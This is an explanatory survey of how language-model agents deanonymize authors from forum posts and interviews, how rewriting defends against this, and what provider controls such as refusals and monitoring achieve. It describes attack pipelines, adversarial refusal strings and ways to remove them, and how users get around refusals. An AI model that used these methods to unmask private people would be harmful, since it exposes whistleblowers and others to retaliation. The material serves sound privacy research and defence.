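In 2006 Netflix published about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers, without their names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) asked how much someone would need to know about a subscriber to find that person's record. Their program scored every record by how well it matched the known ratings and dates, and gave more weight to films that few people had rated. It accepted the best match only if that record scored well above the second best.

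Eight ratings were enough to single out 99% of subscribers, even if two were completely wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. Two ratings were enough for 68% if the dates were accurate to within three days. The researchers also tried the public ratings of a few dozen users of the film website IMDb and found two convincing matches, although nobody confirmed them. The best-matching records scored 28 and 15 standard deviations above the runners-up, compared with no more than 2 for nearly all the other users. One of the matched records contained private ratings that hinted at the person's politics and religion.

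Netflix had released the records of only about an eighth of its subscribers, so the person might not be in the data. To test this case, the researchers removed the person's record and ran the program again. It usually reported correctly that there was no match.

The attack needed tables of films, ratings and dates. Forum posts have no such structure, and before language models, a person had to spend many hours turning them into a table.

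### From posts to a match

Lermen and colleagues used language models to do this work in four stages:

1. **Extract.** A model reads an account's posts and summarizes what they reveal, such as a job, a city or a hobby.
2. **Search.** A program converts each summary into an embedding and finds the candidates with the most similar ones.
3. **Reason.** A model compares the people on this shortlist with the target and picks one or none.
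4. **Calibrate.** Each match gets a confidence score, so that the searcher can discard the doubtful ones.

The team studied three situations: naming the person behind an account, finding a known person's hidden account, and linking two accounts of the same person.

To measure success, the researchers needed to know which accounts belonged to the same person. Unmasking anonymous people would have caused the harm they warn about, so they chose people who had publicly linked their accounts, then removed the links, names and usernames. They also split single Reddit accounts in two and treated the halves as if they belonged to different people.

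For the first situation, the researchers skipped the separate stages and gave each profile to an AI agent that could search the web. The 338 targets were commenters on the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. The agent correctly named 226 of them (67%) and named the wrong person for 25, so 90% of the names it gave were correct. Each attempt cost $1 to $4, or roughly $1.50 to $6 per correct name. On Reddit, the agent identified 13 of 25 academics but only 9 of 36 people who had discussed their careers in software. Many in the software group wrote about generic topics without mentioning an employer or project.

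### What the reasoning stage adds

For the other two situations, the team used the full set of stages and compared them with an adaptation of the Netflix method. The table gives the share of people each version found when 99% of its answers had to be right:

| Task | Candidates | Netflix method | Search only | Search and reasoning | With ranking of matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn page to Hacker News account | 89,000 | 0.1% | 4.4% | 45.1% | – |
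| One film forum to other film forums | 9,781 | 0% | – | 2.8% | – |
| Reddit account before and after a gap of a year | 10,000 | 0.2% | 16.0% | 20.3% | 38.4% |

The film result is low because the profiles contained only opinions about films, and nearly half of the users had mentioned just one film in both places. Recall was 1.2% for those users and 17% for users who had mentioned at least ten films in both places.

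Reasoning raised recall tenfold on the first task, partly by picking better candidates. It also replaced a crude confidence measure, the gap between the two most similar embeddings, with a model's rating of the match. The Reddit experiment separates the two effects. Picking from a shortlist added about four percentage points. Ranking the matches by plausibility, which a model did by comparing them two at a time, then added another 18. At such high precision, much of the benefit therefore comes from identifying which matches to discard.

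The 45.1% is also uncertain. With 445 correct matches, only four mistakes were allowed, so a few more errors could lower it a lot. A separate analysis with the same number of candidates found 33%. At 90% precision, the two results were closer, at 54% and 55%.

### The interviews with scientists

These tests all used people who had made their identities public, but the Anthropic Interviewer dataset allowed a test on people who had not. In December 2025, after removing some identifying details, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which an AI asked professionals about their use of AI. Each of the 125 scientists interviewed had described a recent research project.

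In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) found that 24 of the scientists seemed to discuss published work. Li had a model with web search look for the publications, and it returned matches for seven with very high confidence. Li read those interviews alongside the publications and accepted six of the matches. Some of the matched publications were theses, which have a single author. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. Anthropic replied that the participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

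Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on 33 of the scientists. It named 11. The researchers rejected two of the names because those people's careers contradicted the interviews in some way, and judged the other nine to be right. Their success rate of 27% is close to Li's 25%. They describe the result as 50% more matches than Li found, but they also tried more interviews.

Neither study could confirm its matches. A careful reader can rule out a name that doesn't fit, but a name that fits may still belong to a co-author or to someone in the same laboratory. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, searched for the people behind all 1,250 interviews and tried to reduce this uncertainty by accepting a name only if it came up in at least three of four runs. They ended with 43 matches, or 3.4%. Repetition removes lucky guesses, but a model can make the same mistake in every run.

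### A test with known answers

Wen and Li, of Northeastern University, therefore built a set of 822 simulated interviews. They started with people who had answered questions about themselves on Reddit under their own names and linked to pages about their work. A model used facts from those pages to write invented interviews about AI at work, and the researchers removed names and other direct identifiers. About half of the facts did not appear in the interviews. Thirty people who tried to tell these interviews from real ones were right 49.3% of the time.

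The best five of 15 model set-ups each identified 47–48% of the people. Two of the five used open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash. For the six strongest set-ups with web search, 18–45% of all the names they suggested were right, compared with 89–97% of the names they were highly confident about.

The researchers also tested several protections on 143 interviews, all of which at least one set-up had identified before. This selection explains the high success rate in the first row:

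| Protection | Characters changed | Average success, 12 set-ups | Most successful set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Mask names, places and similar items | 0.42% | 62.0% | 85.3% |
| Mask, then paraphrase | 1.50% | 45.9% | 65.7% |
| Paraphrase the most revealing passages | 0.91% | 48.4% | 72.7% |
| Delete the most revealing passages | 2.64% | 35.1% | 55.9% |
| Replace true details with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% | 56.6% |
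| Instruct the model to protect privacy | 0 | 21.6% | 58.0% |

As in the 2023 Reddit study, masking left many clues in place, such as a job description next to a project and a number of years. The researchers trained a small model to find such clues, using records of how the attacking models had searched. False details worked about as well as deletion, but some models discounted them as transcription errors because they contradicted the rest of the interview.

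The privacy instruction had the lowest average, but its results varied the most. Two set-ups stopped naming people correctly altogether, while Llama 4 Maverick named slightly more people correctly than without the instruction. When a model withheld the name, it had already found it in its searches in 37% of cases, and it still described the person in detail in 58%. Someone running the model to identify a person also has no reason to include the instruction.

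### When the person may not be there

The 45.1% for Hacker News is based on the assumption that everyone the searcher looks for has an account among the candidates. In practice many people do not, which lowers the share of searches that have a match (π in the precision formula given earlier).

Lermen and colleagues measured their method's error rates separately for searches with and without a match, so they could calculate the precision for any value of π. Take an invented method that finds half of the people who are there, and names the wrong person in 5% of searches whether or not there is a match. In 10,000 searches, it does this:

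| Searches with a match to find | Right names | Wrong names | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5,000 | 500 | 91% |
| 50% | 2,500 | 500 | 83% |
| 10% | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| 1% | 50 | 500 | 9% |

The method makes the same number of mistakes in every row, but each row has fewer people to find than the last. The searcher can respond by accepting only the most confident matches. The team reports that, with a strict enough cut-off, its method would still find at least 9% of the people who are there, at 90% precision, even if only one search in 10,000 had a match.

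The experiment was too small to support that claim. In 10 million such searches, 1,000 would have a match, and the method would find 90 of those people. For a precision of 90%, it could give no more than ten wrong names across all 10 million searches. The experiment had only about 5,000 searches without a match. Even if none of them produced a false alarm, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 6 in 10,000, which would mean about 6,000 wrong names and a precision of 1.5%.

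A larger pool of candidates also makes the search harder, but less than one might expect. At 90% precision, recall on Hacker News fell from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000. The researchers fitted a line to the results:

recall in % = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(number of candidates)

Each tenfold increase in the number of candidates lowers the figure by about nine percentage points, so extending the line gives 45% for a million candidates. Without the reasoning stage, the drop is about 14 points. The largest pool tested had 89,000 people, and nobody knows whether the line stays straight beyond that.

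### People who are easy to find

Someone who links a forum account to a LinkedIn page isn't trying to hide, and has probably written more freely about work than an anonymous person would. The edited profiles also kept the names of employers, universities and colleagues. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that such people are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous users, and that the recall they report may be too high. But they argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to other people, because there is no reason for a well-calibrated method to guess wrong more often about them.

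The simulated interviews support this argument but also show why it is less reassuring for a searcher than it sounds. On average, the set-ups that Wen and Li tested confidently identified 51% of the professors, whose work is easy to look up, and 6% of the actors, who share their credits with large casts. They gave about six confident wrong names per 100 interviews in both groups, so 90% of the confident names for professors were right, compared with 48% for actors.

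The same would happen on Hacker News. If the agent correctly identified careful users a tenth as often and still made 25 mistakes, its precision would fall from 90% to 48%. Careful people are therefore less likely to be correctly identified, but about as likely as anyone else to have a stranger's name attached to their account.

Splitting one account in two avoids choosing people who advertise their identity, but the person wrote both halves under one username and had no reason to keep them apart. Someone with a secret second account may write about different subjects, leave out their city or change their style.

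The simulated interviews have the same problem. More than half of the 822 people were journalists, filmmakers, company heads, professors or actors, and all of them had a public page about their work. The 3.4% from the real interviews is therefore a better guide to how many ordinary professionals a searcher could identify from one redacted conversation, although the figure is unconfirmed and comes from a small model.

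### Traits or search?

None of these studies compares profiles that include inferred traits with profiles limited to what people stated, so the contribution of attribute inference by itself is unknown. Lermen and colleagues included both inferred and stated facts in their summaries. In the film experiment, the old and new methods used the same list of extracted reviews, so the rise from 0% to 2.8% came entirely from better matching. On Hacker News, the old method used a fixed list of 332 possible attributes, while the new one used a free-form summary that could include details outside any such list. Even so, most of the improvement came from the reasoning stage, after extraction.

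Web search raised the share of simulated interviews for which Kimi K3 gave a confident name from 12% to 39%, and these names were about as reliable as the ones it gave without search. When the person's name appeared in the search results, models identified the person 91% of the time, but even with the best set-up, the name appeared for only 53% of interviews.

In about half of its correct answers, though, Kimi K3 had searched for the name before any page showed it, so it was checking a guess. When Wen and Li reran the interviews without search, the model still named 81% of the people it had guessed this way, compared with 25% of those it had discovered through search.

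Models also need little special elicitation to trace people. Raising the reasoning setting from none to the highest increased the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra from 39% to 48%, and a similar change increased GPT-5 Mini's from 25% to 39%. On Hacker News, more reasoning helped only when the searcher demanded very high precision. Any attentive reader could notice most of the clues in the night nurse's post. Whether a model could name the nurse may depend mainly on whether the local newspaper put its report about the leeks online.

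## Rewriting a text to hide its author

The night nurse can't take the newspaper report offline, but can change the forum post before publishing it. A careful rewrite might read:

> I'm working nights again and the journey in is slow at the moment. After years in this job I still can't sleep in daylight. At least the garden is quiet in the morning.

The original contained a stated fact (twenty-six years on the wards), clues that need outside knowledge (the tram closure, the allotment) and a clipped style. The rewrite removes the fact and most of the clues, and makes the style less clipped.

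The rewritten text also loses things the author may have wanted to keep, including the dry voice. Readers still learn that the author works nights and sleeps badly, but other nurses won't recognise a colleague, and people stuck on the same replacement bus can't sympathise. Some texts no longer serve their purpose after such changes. For example, a complaint about conditions on one ward is useless if readers can't tell which ward it is about.

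Most experiments test a rewrite against an adversary who sees only the new text and treats it like any other text. Real adversaries may know how the author produced the rewrite and adapt their methods to it. They may also have other texts by the same person, or even the original, for example if the author had already emailed it to a manager.

### Removing names and places

In *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024) retested Microsoft's masking tool on 426 profiles from their earlier Reddit study, each up to about 700 words long. GPT-4 correctly inferred 86.7% of the traits from the original comments and 66.3% from the masked ones.

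According to *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation* (2025), anonymization tools that focus on surface identifiers miss clues that depend on context. For example, they miss a mention of a hook turn, a driving maneuver associated with Melbourne, which can suggest where the author lives.

Removing only some of the evidence may not protect the author. If an author writes that they were 9 when the first iPhone came out and are 25 now, either phrase alone reveals their age, so a tool that removes only one of them does not hide it.

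Masking also leaves every other word in place, so anyone who has the original can match it to the masked version at once.

### Deliberate disguise

Authors can also change their style by hand. In *Adversarial Stylometry*, Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt (2012) asked people with no training in stylometry to hide their style while describing their neighbourhood, and to imitate the novelist Cormac McCarthy while describing their day. The attribution programs of the time did no better than random guessing on the disguised passages. Imitation succeeded up to 67% of the time, depending on the program. Running a text through machine translation didn't work well.

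This was good news for authors, but those programs analysed only style and relied on people writing normally. A language model could use the description of the neighbourhood instead. The volunteers also disguised their style for only a few hundred words, while a pseudonymous blogger would have to do so for years.

Attribution research has since adapted. In April 2024 USC Viterbi, the engineering school of the University of Southern California, described a project to identify authors even when they change subject, using habits such as how they use commas and bullet points. The project, which a US intelligence research agency funds, also develops tools for masking style, on the theory that progress in either identifying or masking authors requires improvement in the other.

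### One model guesses, another edits

Staab and colleagues' own method, adversarial anonymization, uses the attack to guide the defence:

1. One model reads the text and infers the author's traits, with its reasons.
2. A second model receives the text and these inferences, and removes or generalises the passages behind them.
3. The first model tries again on the new text. The loop ends when it can no longer infer the traits or after a set number of rounds.

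With GPT-4 as both attacker and anonymizer, the accuracy of a final GPT-4 attack fell to 45.3% after three rounds and 41.6% after five. When GPT-4 anonymized the text without seeing the attacker's guesses, five rounds protected authors less than two rounds with the guesses. A model built only for paraphrasing barely improved privacy and damaged the text considerably.

Fifty people rated versions of invented texts, and the researchers put the ratings on a scale from 0 to 1:

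| | Microsoft's tool | One round | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Keeps the meaning | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Would use it in place of the original | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.88 |

Each round removes more evidence and more meaning, but even three rounds preserve the text far better than rows of asterisks.

The risk to authors is lower than the 41.6% suggests. After three rounds, GPT-4 still got 46.1% of the country labels right but only 1.3% of the city labels, and a city narrows the search for a person much more. Some of the other correct guesses came from stereotypes. In one case, the editing model had removed every mention of the author's sex, but the attacker guessed it because the text was about lipstick, and no rewrite can prevent such a guess without changing the subject.

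One round cost less than 3.5 cents per comment at the time, so three rounds could cost about ten cents per comment. That is more than twice what it cost to profile a person with GPT-4 in 2023.

The method doesn't address style, and the researchers offer no guarantee against a stronger model or one with background knowledge. An anonymized post may stay online for years while the models that read it improve.

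### "Stop Tracking Me!"

In February 2026 Yan and colleagues published a more targeted version of this loop, called TRACE. It gives the editing model two extra aids. One is a list of the words that a small Llama model pays most attention to just before it guesses the trait. The other is a step-by-step account of how an attacker would reach the guess, with the phrases it relies on. These are the percentages of traits that attackers inferred correctly when GPT-4o did the editing:

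| Attacker and texts | No defence | 2024 method | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 525 invented texts | 71.2 | 25.7 | 26.7 |
| GPT-4o, SynthPAI | 70.6 | 41.9 | 33.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, SynthPAI | 67.5 | 43.9 | 34.7 |
| GPT-4o, real Reddit comments | 78.6 | 41.4 | 30.0 |

TRACE was clearly better than the older method on SynthPAI and on the real comments, though the set of real comments seems to be small. With GPT-4o as editor, it preserved the texts almost as well, scoring 86.7% for usefulness against the older method's 88.3%.

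In one published example, a man in Montreal writes about his teenage passion for James Bond, the Connery films and the gadgets. Editing changed "a bloke in Montreal" to "a person in a city" and the gadgets to "exploring different possibilities". The attacker then guessed that the author was a woman. The edit hid the author's gender, but it also removed most of what the post was about.

The second part of the defence leaves the author's words unchanged and adds a string of characters that makes the attacking model refuse. A program changes random pieces of the string and keeps the changes that make a refusal more likely. The accuracy of Llama 2 7B fell from 53.7% to 1.7%, and that of Llama 3.1 8B from 57.1% to zero. For models that tend to answer anyway, the researchers optimised the string to produce a wrong answer, which cut the accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B from 57.5% to 10.3%.

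The program needs access to the attacking model's next-word probabilities, so the researchers couldn't optimise strings for GPT-4o or Gemini. Strings made for one open model often worked on similar ones. But the defence is weak against an attacker who expects it. When GPT-4o first removed anything odd from the text, Llama 2's accuracy rose to 23.6% and Llama 3.1's to 33.9%. Cutting up to 64 characters from the end raised Llama 2's accuracy to 27.4% but had almost no effect on Llama 3.1's. A human reader can ignore the string, and an attacker with the original text doesn't need to remove it.

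### A mathematical guarantee

Differentially private rewriting is the only one of these methods with a guarantee that holds for every adversary. A program picks the rewrite partly at random, so that no rewrite is much likelier for one original than for another. For any two originals A and B, and any rewrite:

probability of the rewrite, given A ≤ e^ε × probability of the rewrite, given B

The parameter ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. At zero, the rewrite does not depend on the original at all. As in the study of the Federalist Papers, an adversary who compares two possible authors multiplies the initial odds by a ratio of probabilities, but here the ratio cannot exceed e^ε. The rewrite can therefore change the odds by a factor of at most about 2.7 when ε is 1, and about 22,000 when ε is 10. This limit applies even if the adversary knows the method, has other texts by both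 people, or has the two originals and wants to know which one was rewritten.

The same inequality limits how much meaning a rewrite can keep. If one in 1,000 rewrites of a cake recipe would mention a hospital, then with ε at 1, at most 2.7 in 1,000 rewrites of the nurse's post can mention one. For half of them to do so, ε has to be at least 6.2 (the natural logarithm of 500). Keeping five unrelated details of this kind takes an ε of about 31, which would let the odds change by a factor of 31 trillion, more than enough to single out one person in the world. ε also adds up across posts, so twenty posts with an ε of 1 each have a combined ε of up to 20.

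Practical systems therefore tend to accept a large ε and measure the protection by experiment. Utpala, Hooker and Chen (2023), in *Locally Differentially Private Document Generation Using Zero Shot Prompting*, had ChatGPT paraphrase film reviews with some randomness in its choice of words. A classifier could tell positive reviews from negative ones as well as before. The score for identifying the reviewer fell by 46% when the attacker had trained on ordinary reviews, but only by 26% when the attacker adapted to the rewriting. Sentiment is also an easy test of quality, because a review can lose its whole argument and still be recognisably positive.

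### Can paraphrasing stop a model from naming the author?

Those experiments used classifiers or measured traits. Desai and colleagues tested whether an AI paraphrase stops current models from naming an author with no list of candidates. They had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite each text twice, with instructions to make the style less identifiable but keep the content and meaning. Opus 5.5 and Argon then tried to name the authors. The table gives the percentages of correct names, averaged over the two rewrites:

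| Texts | Opus 5.5, before | Opus 5.5, after | Argon, before | Argon, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributed reviews | 41.2 | 15.6 | 40.7 | 14.9 |
| Reddit comments | 16.8 | 10.4 | 10.0 | 6.9 |
| Public journal reviews | 20.8 | 14.8 | 23.5 | 15.2 |
| Stories | 20.1 | 16.4 | 18.6 | 15.8 |
| Papers | 34.7 | 31.4 | 31.7 | 25.0 |

Paraphrasing prevented 62% of Opus 5.5's correct identifications for contributed reviews but only 10% for papers. The rewriting model had instructions to keep the content unchanged, so a paper's subject, a reviewer's citations of their own work and a story's plot could all survive. Subject matter identifies a paper's authors far more often than it identifies a reviewer, which may explain much of the difference. But the contributed reviews came from only six people, so the large drop may not be typical.

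Paraphrasing helped well-known writers least. Of 34 stories by writers whom Opus 5.5 rated very familiar, it named the correct author for 32 before the rewrite and an average of 27.5 after it. These models had probably learned from other texts by the same writers, so the experiment in effect tested an adversary who has such texts. The team did not test Claude Fable 5.2, which names more authors than either model, so the risk today may be higher than the table suggests.

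An author who wants to stay anonymous needs both paraphrasing and adversarial anonymization. The paraphrase in this test changed the style but kept the clues, and adversarial anonymization removes clues without addressing style. In Wen and Li's simulated interviews, masking followed by paraphrasing protected people better than masking alone, though far from completely.

### Does it help if everyone sounds alike?

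Many people now have AI polish their writing for reasons unrelated to privacy. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) had three models rewrite Reddit stories and research abstracts from before ChatGPT's release, with plain instructions such as to rephrase the text or correct its grammar. The variance of writing complexity fell by 21–50% across datasets and models.

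Making texts more uniform protects their authors only if it erases the differences between the texts, rather than shrinking them. If an editor moved every text 29% closer to the average, the variance would fall by half, but the texts would keep their order, and an adversary who knew about the editing could reverse it.

Sourati and colleagues tested this directly with texts by people whose traits were on record. They trained simple classifiers on the original texts and applied them to the rewritten ones. The scores are F1, and the last column gives how much of the classifier's advantage over random guessing was left:

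| Trait | Original | Rewritten | Random guessing | Advantage left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 | 15% |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 | 64% |
| Political affiliation | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 | 58% |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 | 61% |

AI editing nearly erased the signs of age, which were already weak, but left more than half of the others. A classifier trained on rewritten texts would probably recover some of the loss, as the adaptive attacker did with the film reviews. After editing, classifiers also more often mistook writers for older people, men and Democrats. These errors may hide a young Republican woman, but they also give her a false profile.

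People who edit an AI draft also leave traces of their own style in it. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) found that the edited texts were more similar to one another than texts the same people had written unaided. But each person's edited text was still closer to their own unaided style than to other people's, which could help an adversary who has other writing by that person identify them.

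The strongest sign that AI writing can protect an author comes from the public journal reviews in Desai and colleagues' study. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 45% of the reviews that a detector classed as human, 24% of those classed as mixed and 3.5% of those classed as AI-written. The three groups of reviews were written by different people, and the models may have had less information about those who relied on AI. Still, the gap suggests that having a model write the whole text hides an author better than having it polish a draft. An author who does this gives up much of their own voice and perhaps some of the thinking.

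### An adversary with the original

None of these experiments tested how well an adversary could match a rewrite to its original. Matching them is probably easy whenever the rewrite keeps the meaning. Sourati and colleagues compared each original with its rewrite on a scale where 1 is the closest possible match, and 87% of the pairs scored above 0.95. They did not report scores for unrelated texts, so this result doesn't show how often a search would match a rewrite to the right original. But a manager who received a signed complaint last month could recognise a paraphrase of it without software. Rewriting a post that is already public carries the same risk, because somebody may have saved the first version.

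### Who gains, and what it costs them

Rewriting helps most when the author is not well known, has written little else in public and can do without the identifying details. Someone who asks strangers about an illness can usually leave out their city and job and still get good advice. A model is unlikely to identify an author like this by style, so details like these are the greater risk, and adversarial anonymization is good at removing them.

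A peer reviewer loses little by giving up personal style, but also has to drop unnecessary citations of their own papers. A whistleblower has a harder choice, because the details that make the accusation credible are often known to only a few colleagues, who may recognise the author from them even if a language model could not. Famous writers gain the least from rewriting, and for a novelist, removing the voice would defeat the purpose of writing.

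Authors who use an online service to rewrite a text have to send it their original draft, often from an account in their own name. This creates a new record that links them to the text. An author who fears only strangers on a forum may accept that, but a court order or a data breach could expose the record.

Running an open-weight model at home avoids this. In the 2024 tests, Llama 3.1 70B protected authors almost as well as GPT-4, and every local model did better than Microsoft's tool. But a model of that size needs a powerful computer, and smaller ones generally missed more clues or did more damage to the text.

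## What model providers can restrict

Authors can only change their own texts. Providers such as Anthropic and OpenAI decide what their models will answer, who may use them and how much access each user gets, so they can also protect people who don't know that a model might identify them. Most of these controls work only if the adversary uses a model running on the provider's computers.

| Control | What it blocks | Adversary it misses | Cost to legitimate users |
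|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | The answer | Anyone with a model that refuses less | Historians and bias auditors get refusals too |
| Usage policy | Only what the provider enforces | Anyone the provider doesn't notice | Small, if the exemptions are clear |
| Account monitoring | Profiling in bulk | Someone who asks about one person | Less private conversations |
| Limits on fine-tuning and probabilities | Training on labels, and some label-free methods | Anyone with open weights | Less outside research |
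| Removing knowledge of a person | Naming from memory | Anyone who uses clues or web search | Worse answers about that person's work |
| Tests before release | Nothing directly | Everyone, unless the provider acts on the results | Time and money |

### How often models refuse

Models rarely refuse to name an author. In the main experiments of Desai and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 refused most often, but on under 2% of documents. Sometimes a model gave an explanation and then answered that the author was "anonymous", usually because it had too little evidence. Fable 5.2 refused or answered "anonymous" for 6.9% of documents, and Opus 5.5 did so for 6.0%.

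The same model can refuse far more often when people reach it another way. The team gave Fable 5.2 500 public reviews and 500 Reddit comments and simply asked who had written each one, both through the API and through Claude Code:

| | Refusals | Names given | Correct names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, API | 22 | 294 | 128 |
| Reviews, Claude Code | 205 | 64 | 47 |
| Reddit, API | 77 | 296 | 157 |
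| Reddit, Claude Code | 443 | 34 | 22 |

Through Claude Code, the model named the correct author 63% less often for reviews and 86% less often for Reddit. The cause is unclear, because the team had replaced the tool's instructions, switched off its other functions and removed the account holder's email address. When the request was worded differently, the drop was only 20–28%. Still, the result shows that a provider can make refusals common without retraining the model from scratch.

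Refusals removed an even larger share of the wrong names. On Reddit, wrong names fell from 139 to 12, so fewer strangers would be falsely accused. But the remaining names were also more likely to be correct, at 65% instead of 53%.

The model mentioned the harm of naming the wrong person in 422 of its 443 refusals on Reddit through Claude Code, and mentioned privacy in only six. If the risk of error is really why it refuses, it may refuse less as it becomes more accurate, which is when authors most need it to refuse. On reviews, it mentioned the reviewer's anonymity in 78 of 205 refusals, a reason that would still apply if the model were always right.

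Refusals are harder to count when an agent searches the web. Lermen and colleagues tested an agent on 33 interviews with scientists and got no name for 22, but they counted refusals together with cases where the agent had no answer. A model may also refuse to name someone but still describe them in enough detail to identify them, as happened in more than half of the refusals in Wen and Li's simulated interviews. Determined users can get around refusals, so refusals protect best against casual curiosity.

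### Should models refuse more?

Desai and colleagues think developers could reduce the risk by having models refuse more often when asked to identify an author. They told Anthropic and OpenAI about their findings before publishing. They are most worried about people whose safety depends on anonymity, such as whistleblowers, activists and survivors of abuse. Reviewers could also face retaliation from researchers whose papers they rejected.

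But identifying authors also has honest uses. A forensic linguist may need to know whether a suspect wrote a threatening letter, and a literary historian may want to know who wrote an unsigned essay. Investigators also analyze writing to expose coordinated deception, and showing that one author is behind forty supposedly independent accounts is a form of deanonymization. In its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), Anthropic reports that state media, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and news sites.

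A model usually can't distinguish these uses by their purpose, because a manager who pastes in an unsigned complaint can ask the same question as a researcher and lie about the reason. But a model can distinguish some of the tasks. Forensic linguists and historians usually have a list of candidates and samples of each candidate's writing, and someone investigating fake accounts can compare the accounts with one another without naming a person. A model could therefore help with comparisons but decline to name a living private person from a single text. This would stop a stranger who has only a forum post, but it would do little against a manager who has emails from all ten people on the ward.

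Bias audits are harder to accommodate. When Panda and colleagues asked models to describe an author, many assumed a white man. The researchers could detect this only because the models answered. Training a model to decline such questions would hide the assumption without removing it, much as openly favourable answers hid covert prejudice in the dialect study. Auditors would then have to rely on indirect tests, or on access to the model's activations that only the provider can give.

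Providers could make exceptions for users they have vetted. Anthropic already runs verification programmes that loosen some safeguards for approved users in cybersecurity and the life sciences, and a similar programme could serve forensic laboratories and auditors. It would have to judge more than credentials, because a police force that tracks down gay men also has genuine credentials.

The case for refusing is strongest when a user gives a model a single text and asks which private person wrote it. Most people with an honest reason to ask can get an answer another way, and the person named has no say.

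### What the policies forbid

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November, bans identifying or unmasking people "from anonymous or pseudonymous activity" to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm them. Because the ban depends on the user's purpose, someone who unmasks a blogger out of curiosity doesn't clearly break it, although the blogger is just as exposed if the name gets out. The policy exempts journalism, content moderation and authorized security research, as long as they don't serve a banned purpose.

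Anthropic's rules on inferring traits are less direct. It forbids using its models in systems that categorize people by biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation. Elsewhere in the policy, its example of biometric data is facial recognition, and it doesn't mention writing style. Guessing someone's religion from forum posts would more plausibly fall under other rules, such as those against discrimination or against tracking a person's online activity and communications without consent. The rule against building profiles for sale or disclosure applies only when the profile furthers some other banned use.

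OpenAI's wording is broader. *Provision record*, from ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, reproduces a clause that bans classifying individuals by their social behaviour or personal traits, including "profiling, or inferring sensitive attributes". The clause doesn't require harmful intent, so read literally, it would also cover a researcher who asks a model to infer the politics of study volunteers. Its effect depends a good deal on how strictly OpenAI applies it.

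Policy changes can also reduce protection. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, reports that Anthropic dropped a blanket ban on personalized vote targeting in the November version of its policy. Campaigns that tailor their messages have an interest in inferring voters' politics. Anthropic may also agree to different restrictions with some government customers if it judges their safeguards adequate, so the public policy may not show what every government user is allowed to do.

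### Watching for bulk use

A policy restrains only people who choose to follow it, unless the provider looks for violations. Anthropic monitors use of its models and may warn users or slow down, suspend or ban their accounts. OpenAI says people who break its rules may lose access.

Neither statement shows how well monitoring works. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) describes a case in which it failed, where users of xAI's Grok gave it photographs of women and told it to undress them. According to the paper, little was done to stop this, although xAI had threatened to suspend the users.

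Providers can at least measure how often users make forbidden requests. For *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), Anthropic analyzed 250,000 conversations from one week and found requests that violated its election rules in about 0.002% of them, or about five conversations. The same method could estimate how often people ask Claude to identify an anonymous author.

If forbidden requests to unmask people are rare, they are hard to police one conversation at a time. Suppose 20 in every million conversations contain such a request, and a detector catches all of them but also flags one in every 1,000 innocent conversations. In a million conversations, it would correctly flag 20 and wrongly flag about 1,000. If the provider suspended every flagged account, about 98% of the suspensions would be mistakes.

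Bulk use is easier to detect. Someone who wants to profile a million people has to send all of those people's writing through the provider's system, and thousands of similar requests from one customer stand out. Anthropic also forbids coordinating several accounts to avoid detection. But a company that moderates a large forum may send similar requests, so the provider still has to find out what the customer is doing.

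Monitoring therefore works best against the adversaries who benefit most from cheap inference, such as data brokers and fraudsters. A stalker who asks about one ex-partner may send a single message that looks like a request for help understanding a text. To catch that, the provider would have to examine everyone's conversations closely, which would intrude on people who may be writing about their health or their marriage.

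### Weights, fine-tuning and probabilities

A provider can also restrict fine-tuning and what users receive besides text. If the provider runs the training, anyone who fine-tunes a model on labelled posts has to upload them, so the provider can inspect the data or refuse the job. Contrast-Consistent Search and other probes require the model's activations, which an ordinary chat service doesn't supply. Internal Coherence Maximization requires the probability of each label and worked best on base models, and a provider can withhold both the probabilities and the base models.

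These limits have gaps even on closed models. Simple bootstrapping can work with text alone, and plain prompting revealed most of what the blog tests could elicit about gender. Withholding probabilities would also hamper some defenders, because the strings that Yan and colleagues used to make models refuse depend on those probabilities.

Releasing a model's weights removes these limits, because anyone who downloads a base model can read its probabilities and activations. Label-free methods make this more serious because they need no collection of texts labelled by author and, with bootstrapping, very little computing. Refusals in the published model don't help much either, because a base model hasn't been trained to refuse.

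Naming authors from memory is a partial exception. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the only open-weight model in that test, named 5% of the ICML reviewers, compared with 55% for Fable 5.2. For now, a provider that restricts its best closed model may therefore be withholding a capability that an adversary can't easily get elsewhere. But one open model is weak evidence. Desai and colleagues also tested how well models distinguish human from AI prose, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, another open-weight model, scored 83% to DeepSeek's 71%. They didn't test Kimi on naming people.

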